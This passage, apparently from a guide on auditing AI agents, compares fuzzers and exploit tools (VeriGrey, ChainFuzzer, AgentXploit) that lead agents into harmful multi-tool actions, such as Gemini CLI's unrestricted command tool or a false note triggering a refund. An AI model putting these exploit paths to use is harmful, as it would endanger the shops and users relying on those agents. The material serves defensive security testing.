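The table overstates the benefit of grey-box testing. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey still had a 59.6% success rate without using the tool sequences, so about two thirds of its 33-point lead came from other differences, mainly better prompts, which a black-box tester could also write. Seeing the tool calls accounts for the remaining 11 points. It helped more on the hardest goals, where it raised success from 21.6% to 43.3%. The researchers also built the black-box tester themselves, because the code for the published system that inspired it was not available.

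In a smaller test on Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals and the black-box tester achieved six. Many of Gemini CLI's tools could work only inside the project folder, but its command tool had no such limit, and the three extra successes depended on this difference. A source reviewer could notice the difference by comparing the functions, without writing any hostile prompts, but the fuzzer showed that the model could be led to exploit it.

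Combining source analysis with testing helps when a defect involves several tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) traced how one tool's output could reach another tool's dangerous operation, then tried to run those sequences in 20 open-source agent applications. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. That percentage probably overstates their share of all defects, because the system was designed to look for such sequences. But a team that tests `save_note` and `issue_refund` separately would miss a false note that leads to a refund.

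AgentXploit also reads the source before it attacks the running program. On 72 known vulnerabilities, it identified the right path in 71.8% of cases and completed both steps in 59.3%. When given a description of the vulnerability, it produced a working exploit in 88.0% of cases. Finding the path was therefore the harder part, at least for this system and the one model family it used. In one repository, two of the five candidate paths it reported were false alarms.

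### What the source doesn't show

Several lines in the retry-job finding depend on facts outside the repository. Someone has to confirm that the scheduler runs `nightly_job` in the live system and that the live version matches the code under review. Environment variables or an administrator's settings may also override defaults, including the time limit for `ask_person`.

Settings can be hard to interpret even when the reviewer has them all. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's access rules, which can apply globally or to one agent, session or tool, and have a complicated order of precedence. An automated audit may pass a policy that doesn't do what its owner wanted. The reviewer should query the running system for its effective permissions, then try a few actions it ought to refuse.

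Hosted components are harder to inspect because the shop can't read the code of its model provider, fraud service or payment provider. Any of them may also change without a new version of the refund agent. Amazon's repair to its agent service, for example, required no change by customers, so a review of a customer's source code would have shown neither the flaw nor the fix. The shop can ask the provider what it checks, test the service as its contract allows and record the date.

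The payment credential's live permissions can change the finding. If the credential can only reverse earlier charges, the retry job can't send $5,000 to a stranger, although it can still refund an order without approval. A test with the provider's practice account can't confirm the live credential's permissions, because the two accounts' credentials may differ. Someone with access to the live account should check the credential's settings before the shop decides how serious the defect is.
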